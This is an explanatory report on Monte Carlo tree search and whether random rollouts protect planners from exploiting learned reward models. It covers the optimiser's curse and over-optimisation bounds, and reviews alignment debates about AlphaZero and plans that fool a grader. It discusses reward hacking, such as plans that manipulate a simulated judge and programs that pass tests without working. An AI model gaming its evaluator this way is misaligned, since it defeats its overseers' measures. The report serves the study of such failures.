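# Whether Planning with Random Rollouts Resists Exploitation of Learned Reward Models

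## Random rollouts, learned evaluators and over-optimisation

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses a move in a game, or an action in a longer plan, by simulating many possible futures and averaging their outcomes. In its original form, it evaluates a new position with a random rollout, or playout, which plays random moves from that position until the game ends and records who won. Many later programs instead use a learned evaluator, a trained model that scores a position, plan or answer.

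Learned evaluators are fast and often very good, but they make mistakes, and a planner that searches for the highest score tends to find plans that they overrate. A rollout that ends in a real win or loss seems to leave no such errors to exploit. How far this holds depends on which other parts of the planner are learned.

### Games and plans as trees

A game such as chess or Go can be drawn as a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position with branches of its own. The branches end at terminal positions, where the rules determine the result. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual scoring convention, in which an unfinished position earns 0 and a finished one earns +1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss (some programs use 1, ½ and 0).

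Planning problems outside games can be modelled as Markov decision processes, which have states, actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The planner looks for the action with the highest expected total future reward, often with later rewards discounted slightly. A game against an opponent also fits this model once we assume a policy for the opponent, usually the program's own with the roles reversed.

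If a game tree is small, a program can compute the best move exactly by working backwards from the endings, but chess and Go are far too big for that. Traditional chess programs search to a limited depth and apply a hand-written evaluation to the positions where they stop. This worked well for chess but badly for Go, because nobody had a reliable way to evaluate an unfinished Go position. In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined a growing tree with random playouts in a Go program, Crazy Stone, to avoid this problem. The same year Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied the best-known rule for deciding which moves to simulate next, and proved that with it the chance of picking a wrong move shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. Browne and colleagues list as one of the great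 benefits of Monte-Carlo tree search that it needs values only for terminal positions, not intermediate ones.

### The four steps of a simulation

Each position stored in the program's tree is called a node. For each node, the program records the number of simulations that have passed through it (its visits, $N$) and the average result of those simulations ($Q$). It repeats four steps until its time runs out.

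The first is selection. The program starts at the root and walks down the stored tree, at each node taking the child $j$ with the largest value of

$$Q_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_j}}$$

where $Q_j$ is the child's average result, $N_j$ is the child's visits, $N$ is the visits of the node it hangs from, and $c$ is a constant. With $c=\sqrt{2}$ and results between 0 and 1 this is the UCB1 formula (for "upper confidence bound"), which statisticians devised for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The left-hand term favours the best-looking move. The right-hand term is large for moves with few visits, and it creeps upwards as the program spends simulations on their siblings, so no move drops out for good. A move with no visits counts as infinitely attractive, which means the program tries everything once. In a two-player game it flips the sign of the results at alternate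 levels, so that each side picks the moves that are good for itself.

Expansion begins when the walk reaches a position with an untried move. The program plays that move and adds the new position to the tree.

The next step is evaluation, in which the program assigns a number $R$ to the new node. Older texts call this step "simulation" because at the time it nearly always meant a rollout. If the new node is terminal, the standard algorithm, as described in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024), uses the true result.

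The last step is backup. The program carries $R$ back along the path to the root, and at each node on the way it adds 1 to $N$ and then adjusts the average:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{R - Q}{N}$$

This is the mean of all the results so far, written so that the program does not have to store them. When time is up, the program plays the root move with the highest average or the one with the most visits. These are usually the same move, but when they differ, the high average may come from a few lucky simulations. Browne and colleagues mention that the Go program Erica kept searching whenever the two differed, which raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%.

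When simulations are few, averaging over all the moves below a node can estimate its value more accurately than taking the value of the best move. Coulom compared the two methods on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself, measuring error against a value computed from twice as many simulations. With 128 simulations, taking the best move's value gave an average overestimate of 37 points on a board with 81 points, while averaging gave an underestimate of about 3. At 262,144 simulations, both errors were below one point. The overestimate arises because, with few simulations, the move with the top score is mostly the luckiest one. Crazy Stone had no learned evaluator, so taking the maximum of noisy estimates is enough to inflate values.

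### Ways to evaluate a new position

The kind of rollout that takes the least computation is uniformly random. Both sides choose among their legal moves with equal probability until the game is over, and the program records the result. Both sides play equally terribly, but over many rollouts the side that started in the better position tends to win more often.

An informed rollout policy draws more sensible moves. Crazy Stone used a few hand-written rules for urgent captures, and Browne and colleagues note that by 2011 all the top Go programs of this type used some knowledge of the game, often as patterns of stones. Better moves take longer to choose, so the program runs fewer rollouts in the same time, though each may be less noisy. Whether a programmer writes the policy by hand or trains it, each rollout still runs to the end of the game and produces a real game result.

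The remaining option is a learned evaluator, typically a value network, a neural network trained to predict the outcome from an unfinished position. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has one that returns a number between −1 and +1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the network supplies a value where playing to the end would take too much computation. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, combined a value network's output with the results of rollouts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use rollouts, which DeepMind (2017) described as "fast, random games".

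The terms "MCTS" and "rollout" don't reliably indicate which of these a program uses. MCTS doesn't require rollouts. At the edge of the tree, the pseudocode of Kocsis and Szepesvári just calls a function named Evaluate, and in one of their experiments, about steering a sailing boat, that function returned the optimal value with random noise added. A rollout also doesn't always play to the end. In the version of MCTS in Murphy's overview, the rollout stops at some depth and a value function supplies the rest. This report groups a planner like that with the learned evaluators because its simulations look random but each ends with a learned score.

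### One simulation by hand

For example, a puzzle might last four moves, each left or right, which gives sixteen possible endings. Some endings solve the puzzle (result 1) and the others fail (result 0). The program has run eight simulations. Six went left at the root and four of these succeeded, for an average of 0.667. Two went right and one succeeded, for an average of 0.5.

With $c=\sqrt{2}$, the selection formula gives $0.667 + \sqrt{2\ln 8/6} = 1.50$ for left and $0.5 + \sqrt{2\ln 8/2} = 1.94$ for right. The program goes right, although right has the worse average, because it has tried right only twice. From there it has already tried left but not right, so it plays right again and adds the position "right, right" to the tree.

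Two moves remain. The program tosses a coin for each, gets left and then right, and reaches an ending that fails, so $R$ is 0. In the backup, the new node gets one visit and an average of 0. The node "right" goes from two visits to three, and its average falls from 0.5 to $0.5 + (0-0.5)/3 = 0.333$. The root goes from 5 successes in 8 to 5 in 9. If the program applies the formula again, it gets 1.52 for left and 1.54 for right. It would still choose right, but the ninth result has almost switched its choice to left.

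Suppose that all four endings beyond "right, right" are failures. Then any rollout policy, however good or bad, returns 0 from that position, but a value network could wrongly return 0.9. That would raise the average for "right" to 0.633, where the rollout would have lowered it to 0.333, and the selection score for "right" would become 1.84. This biases the search towards the part of the tree that the network overvalues.

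This does not last in a four-move puzzle, because the tree soon reaches the endings. A program like AlphaZero uses the real result wherever its tree contains a finished game, so the failures would lower the average. In a long game, most of the tree stops well short of any ending, so the program has to rely on the network's estimates.

### Exploiting an evaluator, and over-optimisation

Exploiting an evaluator means selecting a plan because the evaluator overrates it. In work on multi-armed bandit problems, "exploitation" instead means favouring the move that looks best. Over-optimisation occurs when further search or training raises the measured score while the true objective falls.

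Suppose a delivery firm plans its routes with a model that predicts driving times to within a few minutes for almost every route. The training data predate the closure of a bridge, so the model predicts 20 minutes for the route across it, when the detour actually takes 90. A planner that compares five of the 500 possible routes will probably miss this one and choose a route whose predicted and actual times are both 35 minutes. A planner that compares all 500 chooses the route across the bridge. With the same model, the extra searching improves the predicted time from 35 minutes to 20 but increases the actual time from 35 minutes to 90.

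In research on language models, the proxy reward is the score that a system optimises, and the gold reward is what people really prefer. Nobody observes the gold reward directly, so experimenters often use a larger model in its place. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the gold reward, and likens optimisation to choosing from a series of random draws using noisy comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) had earlier measured the gap between the two rewards.

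A gap between predicted and true performance can appear long before true performance starts to fall. If the delivery planner had picked a route with a predicted time of 25 minutes and a real time of 33, it would have exploited an error in the model but still beaten the 35-minute route. Exploitation is therefore more common than over-optimisation but less harmful, and evidence of exploitation is not enough to show that over-optimisation has occurred.

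### Where a learned component can enter

Four parts of a planner can be learned: the reward at the end, the value of unfinished positions, the simulator that predicts the result of each action, and the policy that proposes moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero designed to plan without knowing the rules.

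| Program | Reward at the end | Unfinished positions | Simulator | Move proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | rules of Go | random rollouts | rules of Go | hand-written rules |
| AlphaZero | rules of the game | learned | rules of the game | learned |
| MuZero | learned | learned | learned | learned |

Random rollouts replace the learned value of unfinished positions. They leave everything else as it was.

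The reward at the end is the easiest to overlook, because in Go the rules determine it. Most tasks have no such rule. There is no formula for how good an essay is, for example, so developers train a reward model, a learned evaluator that predicts how good a result is, often from human judgements. Even a planner that writes every essay to the end still depends on a learned score for each one. Self-driving cars have a similar difficulty. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS to find a few promising trajectories for a car, and then a scorer trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one. Even if the tree search used pure rollouts, the scorer would still make the final choice.

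In games, a learned value network evaluates unfinished positions. In reasoning tasks, the learned evaluator may be a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an argument. MuZero uses a learned function for this evaluation, where older programs ran random rollouts. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) lists this change as one of MuZero's two key departures from traditional tree search.

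A rollout's result depends on the simulator it runs in. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, defines both the transition function and the reward function as "possibly estimated", and a rollout that uses estimated functions gives an estimated result. If the delivery firm simulated each drive street by street instead of predicting times, and its map wrongly showed the bridge as open, the simulated van would cross it in 20 minutes every time. AlphaZero uses the true rules to determine the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero checks legal moves at the root of its search and relies on its network for the rest. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search does not treat finished games differently. It can continue past the end of a game, where the value is still the network's prediction, so MuZero lacks the correction that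 saves AlphaZero in a short puzzle.

A learned policy does its work in the selection step. Programs in the AlphaZero line use a formula close to

$$Q_j + c\,P_j\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_j}$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the policy network gives to move $j$ before any search. A move with a tiny $P_j$ gets few visits, and a strong reply that the policy rates as unlikely may go unexamined for a long time. The network has put no false value on anything in this case. It has steered the search away from the evidence, and a bad plan can keep a good average because the program hardly ever simulates the reply that refutes it.

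### What "random" leaves open

The case for random rollouts is clearest when the simulator is exact, the final reward is what people care about, and every rollout runs to the end. Even then, "random" can mean two things. Uniform rollouts choose each legal move with equal probability, so they use nothing learned. Rollouts can also be sampled from a trained policy, in which case training determines which moves are likely. For example, a language model might write twenty different continuations of a half-finished proof while a checker records how many succeed.

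In both cases, the average estimates how a position turns out when the rollout policy plays it, but the planner needs an estimate of how it turns out under best play. The difference is called rollout bias. If the opponent has a single winning reply in a chess position and the rollouts seldom play it, the position may look good and the planner may choose it for that reason, even though no learned score is involved.

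The reward at the end of a rollout may also fail to match the intended objective. Winning is itself the objective in Go, but a program's tests are only conditions that someone wrote in the hope that only working programs would pass. A search through enough programs may find one that passes the tests but does not work. The rollout counts this as a success, although it is an accepted error, meaning a result that passes the outcome check but fails the intended task.

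So there are two questions about a planner that evaluates unfinished positions only by rollouts to the end. What conditions must its simulator, final reward and rollout policy meet for it to stop choosing plans on the basis of overestimates? And when one of those conditions fails, which errors will more search still find?

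## Arguments about what a tree search optimises

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have argued about these questions mostly in essays and forum comments. Two of them, Gwern Branwen and Alex Turner, disagree about whether AlphaZero plans for the real result of the game, as Branwen holds, or mostly for whatever its value network rates highly, as Turner holds. Their disagreement builds on an older argument of Turner's about any agent that picks its plans by score.

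### Plans that fool the grader

Turner considers a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. The agent looks at every possible plan, picks the one with the highest score (an operation called argmax), and carries it out. Suppose the developers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many each plan will produce.

Any practical grader makes some mistakes. An agent that picks the best-scoring of $n$ plans partly selects for plans whose scores are too high, and this effect, the optimiser's curse, gets stronger as $n$ grows. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give $10^{20}$ plans. Turner argues that a space this large will contain plans that wrongly get enormous scores, for example by manipulating a simulated human judge. Argmax will return one of those plans, even if the grader is accurate about almost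 all the others.

Turner illustrates this with a schoolboy whose only aim is a high rating from his mental model of his mother. At first he works hard, as she hopes. Then he notices that the model gives higher ratings to days spent near the gym teacher, whom his mother has a crush on, and he starts to neglect his work. A boy who cared about working hard would have no reason to look for this loophole.

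The argument applies only to agents that search widely and pursue little besides the score. It doesn't cover someone who thinks of five things to do this afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun. For the agents it does cover, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

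Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. Shah also doubted that giving an agent the right values directly would avoid the problem. If the developers accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may end up valuing pictures, and it will pursue them just as hard. I think Shah is right that a grader's imperfection alone doesn't establish Turner's conclusion, because the harm its errors do depends on how strong the search is compared with the grader.

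Turner also accepted that a cap on the score would matter. If no plan can score above 1, some good plans may reach the maximum, and the question is then how many bad plans also reach it. In finished games of Go, none do, because the rules never score a loss as a win. An exhaustive search over complete games therefore finds no false scores.

### The network as a cache

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to high reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a program trained this way need not be trying to get reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner adds that nobody has used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise its reward.

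Branwen replied in the comments that this ignores programs that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner answered that AlphaZero is no exception, because its tree search takes most of its values from a network. That network may have learnt to track winning, capturing pieces or something stranger that correlated with reward in training. If most of the "optimization power" came from a search on the reward itself, Turner would agree that the system optimises reward.

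Branwen called AlphaZero's network "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm". A cache stores answers so that a program doesn't have to recompute them, and adding one to a function doesn't change what the function computes. On this view, the network saves the search from playing every line to its end. If the network misjudges a position, a deeper search will reveal the error, and with enough search every line ends in a true result. The network's values also came from real rewards, so Branwen expects further training to correct them.

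Branwen and Turner discussed the subject again in the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, an essay about how AI systems might come to care about the long term. Branwen described AlphaZero as expanding the game tree to its terminal nodes, with a fixed reward for winning or losing. Turner again conceded the point about MCTS that uses reward at the leaves and denied that it applies to AlphaZero.

Turner's description of an ordinary mid-game search is more accurate. According to a textbook passage quoted in the forum thread *Fig's shortform*, each simulation in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, ended at a leaf of the current search tree rather than at the end of a game. Steven Byrnes, another participant in these debates, made the same point about AlphaZero, whose search uses the true result only when the game is nearly over.

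A value network also differs from an ordinary cache in that it guesses the values of positions it has never seen, rather than returning answers the program has already computed. A wrong guess can change the move the program chooses. Training corrects the guess only if the program meets similar positions often enough. Byrnes doubted that this would happen in a changing world with too many actions to try and some that can't be undone.

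### Giving up territory to win

Branwen's main example is how Go programs that use tree search play. They give up territory or stones when they are ahead, if that makes the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. They do this because the search passes back only wins and losses, not the size of the win.

The behaviour is real, but programs without any playouts show it too. Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero that evaluates positions with a network alone, also plays moves that lose points. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the win-or-lose reward used in training, which is the same for a win by 40 points as for a win by half a point. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that these programs aim to capture stones, but Turner had already listed winning among the things the network might have learnt to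 track.

Pasqualini and colleagues also trained a version of the program to predict the score difference on a small 9-by-9 board. It lost 14 of 15 games against a strong amateur. In several balanced positions, it played to increase its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. This shows how much the choice of target matters, but not whether the search or the network was responsible, because the researchers changed the target in both.

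A better test would train the network to predict the score difference while still counting finished games in the tree only as wins or losses. If Branwen's account describes practical play, the program should start choosing safe wins at search budgets people use, whereas Turner's account predicts that it would keep taking territory until the game is almost over.

### Unlimited search

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up what AlphaZero would do with unlimited search and what it does with the limited search it can run in practice.

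Branwen is right about unlimited search in a game like Go. AlphaZero uses its network to evaluate each unfinished position only once, when it adds the position to the tree. If the whole game tree contains $M$ unfinished positions, the network supplies at most $M$ of the $N$ results that the search averages, a share that shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. All the other results come from the rules of the game. Convergence theorems then show that the search eventually concentrates on the best moves.

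A theorem settles what a tree search optimises if the program meets its conditions. The game must end, the simulator must be exact, the search must use the true results of finished games, and it must keep visiting every move. MuZero fails the third condition because its search never uses true results. A lost match is not evidence against the theorem, since the search in any real match is finite.

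The final reward may differ from what the developers want. Branwen says that such a search would choose to lose if losing brought more reward. If a reward model scores the finished plans, unlimited search removes the effect of the value network's errors and converges on the plan that the reward model scores highest. This is Turner's argmax over a flawed grader. Branwen's conclusion about the limit is therefore reassuring for Go, where the rules determine who wins, but worrying for essays scored by a learned reward model.

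### A real budget

With a limited budget, the important quantities are how many simulations reach the end of a game and how wrong the network is where the others stop. Let $f$ be the fraction that reach a finished game, and let $\bar e$ be the network's average error on the unfinished positions where the rest end. Those errors shift the average at the root by

$$(1-f)\,\bar e$$

If 20 of 1,000 simulations reach the end and the network overrates the other leaves by 0.3 on average, the root average is too high by $0.98 \times 0.3 = 0.294$. Doubling the share of simulations that reach the end, from 2% to 4%, reduces this error only to 0.288.

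More search can still help a great deal by changing $\bar e$. If the network doesn't detect a capture until two moves before it happens, searching a few moves deeper will reach positions where the network detects it, long before the end of the game. But if the mistake persists for 40 moves, all the affected leaves may share it, and averaging thousands of them won't remove it. The search also favours branches with high values, so the leaves it visits tend to be more overrated than typical positions.

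With random rollouts to the end of the game, $f$ is 1 at any budget and this error disappears, leaving rollout bias. Turner's concession about searching on direct reward applies better to rollouts than to AlphaZero, but it doesn't cover this bias.

In the thread under *Non-myopia stories*, the commenter faul_sname argued that planning works best only if value estimates are close enough to the truth, and that even in Go they are not. faul_sname cited attacks that beat KataGo, a strong Go program, even when it used ten million visits per move. Branwen replied that programs that don't plan tend to be even more vulnerable. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the planner's estimates are accurate.

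Small solved games allow a direct check because the correct value of every position is available. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, study AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which both players always have the same moves available. They start by observing that strong play need not be perfect. To decide between Turner and Branwen at a real search budget, it would help to know whether the wrong moves disappear as the search grows, and whether the network overrates those that remain.

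### Planning without full maximisation

If the problem is choosing the plan that a flawed grader scores highest, an agent could search less hard. One proposal is to train a generator on good plans and sample from it, using the grader's scores only to influence the choice slightly.

A commenter on Turner's argument replied that this kind of sampling is basically maximisation with a cost added. If $P$ is the generator's distribution over plans and $U$ is the grader's score, the agent chooses a new distribution $\pi$ to maximise

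$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ departs from $P$. The solution is $\pi(x) \propto P(x)\,e^{U(x)}$. Another commenter offered a counterexample: getting GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay in praise of a company. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Ordinary sampling should give a reasonable essay, but a search for the highest-scoring sequence might just return "good" 600 times. The formula escapes this example because it maximises over distributions, so the agent doesn't simply pick the single best-scoring plan. But a high enough score can still overcome a low starting probability. If the generator produces good plans 10% of the time and grader-fooling plans once in a billion, the fooling plans become the likelier choice once their score is higher by more than $\ln 10^8 \approx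 18.4$.

Quantilisation avoids this by sampling at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the generator's plans. Plans that the generator would produce one time in a billion are then selected at most one time in ten million, however high their scores. Turner objected that someone still has to choose the generator and the threshold. If the generator draws plans uniformly at random, even the top 1% may contain hardly any that produce diamonds.

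Staying close to a good generator has some theoretical support. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents a theorem that gives a lower bound on how much true reward a policy gains over a reference policy. The theorem supports optimising the measured reward while staying near the situations that the reference policy visits.

AlphaZero's policy network is also a kind of generator, but its influence fades as the search grows. In the selection formula, a move that has received nearly all of the $N$ visits gets a bonus of about $cP_j/\sqrt{N}$. Increasing $N$ from 100 to 10,000 cuts that bonus to a tenth, so the choice depends more on the values. Extra search thus removes some of the protection that a good generator provides.

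Another proposal relies on the agent's foresight. Charles Foster pointed out that an argmax agent evaluates what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it chose plans by method Y. An agent that also evaluated methods would predict that a search over all plans ends in one that its grader wrongly rates highly, and it would use another method. Turner likewise thinks a sensible agent would rule out large parts of the space and consider only a few plans. Shah replied that an agent can't act on the thought "my grader is mistaken" unless something other than the grader influences its decisions. The proposal needs that extra component, whose judgement could also be wrong.

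Wei Dai, another participant, asked whether such an agent would still maximise over the plans it had not ruled out. People consider few plans and still fall for scams and cults. Turner agreed that the risk remains but thought it was much smaller than with a search that seeks out errors.

Dai also argued that an AI that doesn't maximise fully would lose a fair contest against one that does. Turner thought this was backwards, since a full maximiser wastes effort defending its grader against its own search. Each has a point, but in different settings. In Go, with exact results and unlimited search, full maximisation can't lose to anything weaker. With noisy values and a small search budget, it can do worse. In Crazy Stone, Coulom found that taking the best move's value gave a far larger error than averaging. When the final score is itself learned, a competitor that maximises it fully may win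 on that score and still fail at the task.

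## Theory of selection: why fixed errors get exploited

Turner's argument about graders relies on the optimiser's curse, a theorem about choosing between options with uncertain values. The theorem applies to every imperfect way of scoring plans, including random rollouts. Rollouts differ from learned evaluators in how extra computation affects their errors.

### Why the winner's score is too high

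Suppose a planner scores $n$ plans with true values $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Each score $s_i$ is the plan's true value plus an error with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen plan's score is still too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen plan $w$ and the truly best plan $b$. Then

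$$s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_w - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $v_b$ is at least as large as $v_w$, and the second because $s_w$ is the highest score. The right-hand side is the error on plan $b$, which averages zero because the errors do not affect which plan is $b$. The left-hand side, the error on the winner, must therefore average at least zero, and more than zero if the errors sometimes make a worse plan win.

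A planner can overrate the winning plan without choosing badly. If all the plans are equally good, the winner's score is badly inflated, but no choice is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision maker who wants to minimise regret cares only about true outcomes, and suggests that choosing by raw scores should do well for that purpose.

Smith and Winkler's example has three plans worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, whose scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. When $\Delta$ is 0, the chosen plan's score is too high by 0.85 on average. When $\Delta$ is 1, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the chosen plan's score is too high by 0.54 on average. When $\Delta$ is 3, these figures are 98% and 0.07. The 2006 article gave the average error for $\Delta=1$ as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

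### Searching more plans

Now let all $n$ plans be worth exactly 0, again with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The winning score is then just the largest of $n$ errors. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate its average by $(0.2069\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$, which gives these values:

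| Plans compared | Average winning score | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 0 |

The inflation grows slowly as the search considers more plans. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations for $n$ plans, even if the errors are correlated. For Turner's $10^{20}$ plans, the bound is only 9.6 standard deviations.

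In most problems some plans really are better than others. If the true values are also normal with standard deviation 1, then on average half of the winning plan's score is true value. The best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 but has a true value of about 1.8, while the best of 10,000 scores about 5.5 and has a true value of about 2.7. The planner exploits the evaluator more as the search grows, because the gap between score and true value widens from 1.8 to 2.7, but its plans also get better. The optimiser's curse therefore doesn't produce over-optimisation unless the errors have a less convenient distribution than this one.

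### Scoring the same plans by rollout

Suppose instead that the planner scores 1,000 plans by random rollouts, and that every plan has a 50% chance of winning each rollout. A plan's score is the fraction of its $m$ rollouts that win.

| Rollouts per plan | Average winning score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

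With one rollout each, about 500 plans get a perfect score. More rollouts average out the luck. With $m$ rollouts per plan, the standard deviation of each score is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so for large $m$ the inflation is about $3.24 \times 0.5/\sqrt{m}$. Searching more plans increases the inflation, but to keep it under a given bound, $m$ only has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of plans. Going from a thousand plans to a million only doubles the rollouts needed per plan.

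The planner can also remove the bias with much less computation by testing the winner again. Suppose it has run 100 rollouts per plan, 100,000 in total, and the winner scored about 0.66. It can run 100 more on the winner, which adds 0.1% to the computation, and count only those. Their average will be 0.5, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, because the new results had no influence on which plan won.

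Calling a learned evaluator repeatedly doesn't reduce its error the way extra rollouts average out sampling noise. If a value network overrates a position by 0.4, it will overrate it by 0.4 on every call. Using more computation to evaluate more plans exposes the search to more of the network's fixed errors.

MCTS with rollouts does much of this retesting automatically. A move with a luckily high average attracts more visits, each visit adds a fresh rollout, and the average falls back towards its proper value. An unlucky move gets few visits, so it can stay underrated for longer. When a network evaluates positions, extra visits extend the tree to new positions instead of adding fresh rollouts, which helps only if the network judges those positions more accurately.

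But the rollouts have to be fresh, because a program that reused the same random numbers every time it evaluated a plan would turn luck into a fixed error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a similar effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it answers more test questions correctly. The results were real, but every round used the same questions. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when the test had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

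Fresh data can't correct the errors of a model that has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the data come from random assignment, and separate data are used to choose a treatment and to evaluate it. The model is accurate except in a region with little data, but optimising moves the choice into that region, so the chosen treatment has a high predicted outcome and a real outcome of zero. Rollouts also have a fixed error, called rollout bias, that repetition can't average away.

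### Rare errors and heavy tails

Developers usually know an evaluator's average error on typical plans, but the result of a large search depends mostly on its errors on unusual ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks one. They measure the reward model by $\varepsilon$, its root-mean-square error over the answers the language model ordinarily writes.

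A reward model with a small $\varepsilon$ can still make large errors on a few answers. Suppose it is right about all answers except a fraction $1/N$, which it overrates by $a$. Its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2 = a^2/N$, so $a = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A batch of $N$ answers has about a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $a$ is 0.1 when $N$ is 100 and 1 when $N$ is 10,000, which is the full range of a 0-to-1 scale.

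Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-$N$ falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $C$ is large if the language model seldom writes answers as good as those of the comparison policy. The first term shrinks because a larger batch is likelier to contain a good answer. The second grows because it's also likelier to contain an overrated one. The bound is lowest when $N$ is around $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, so an evaluator that is accurate on average can still cause over-optimisation.

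*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the effect of selection depends on the shape of the error distribution. It writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and considers the plans that score above a high threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. If $X$ is independent of $V$ and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of $V$, the average true value of the selected plans approaches the average of all plans as the threshold rises, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. If $X$ is independent of $V$ and has sufficiently light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected plans grows without limit.

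For example, let $V$ be normal with standard deviation 1, and let errors exceed a large $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A plan could score above 10 because it is worth more than 10, with probability about $10^{-23}$, or because its error is about 10 or more, with probability about $10^{-3}$. Almost every plan that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, a plan scoring 10 would typically be worth 5.

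Penalizing a policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model doesn't reliably prevent it from exploiting errors in the reward model. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can choose extreme outputs so rarely that the divergence stays close to zero, while those outputs score high enough to make the average score arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

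Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Over-optimisation still happens with reward models, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors depend on true value. If only mediocre plans have large errors, a search for high scores will find mediocre plans even when the tails are light.

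A value network with outputs between −1 and +1 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, and neither can a rollout that ends in a win or a loss, so the calculation with rare errors is more relevant to game programs. Heavy tails could still affect rollouts in a task like trading shares, where one enormous simulated profit might determine which plan is chosen.

### How errors move up a tree

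The table of winning scores also applies to maximising backups. Suppose a one-player puzzle has ten moves at every step, and a program searches $d$ steps ahead, giving each node the value of its best child. The program in effect chooses the best of $10^d$ leaves. If all the leaves are worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, the value at the root is on average 1.54 after one step, 2.50 after two and 3.86 after four.

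Averaging backups do much better here. With four steps, each of the ten moves at the root has 1,000 leaves below it, and their average error has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Choosing the best move then inflates the value by only 0.05.

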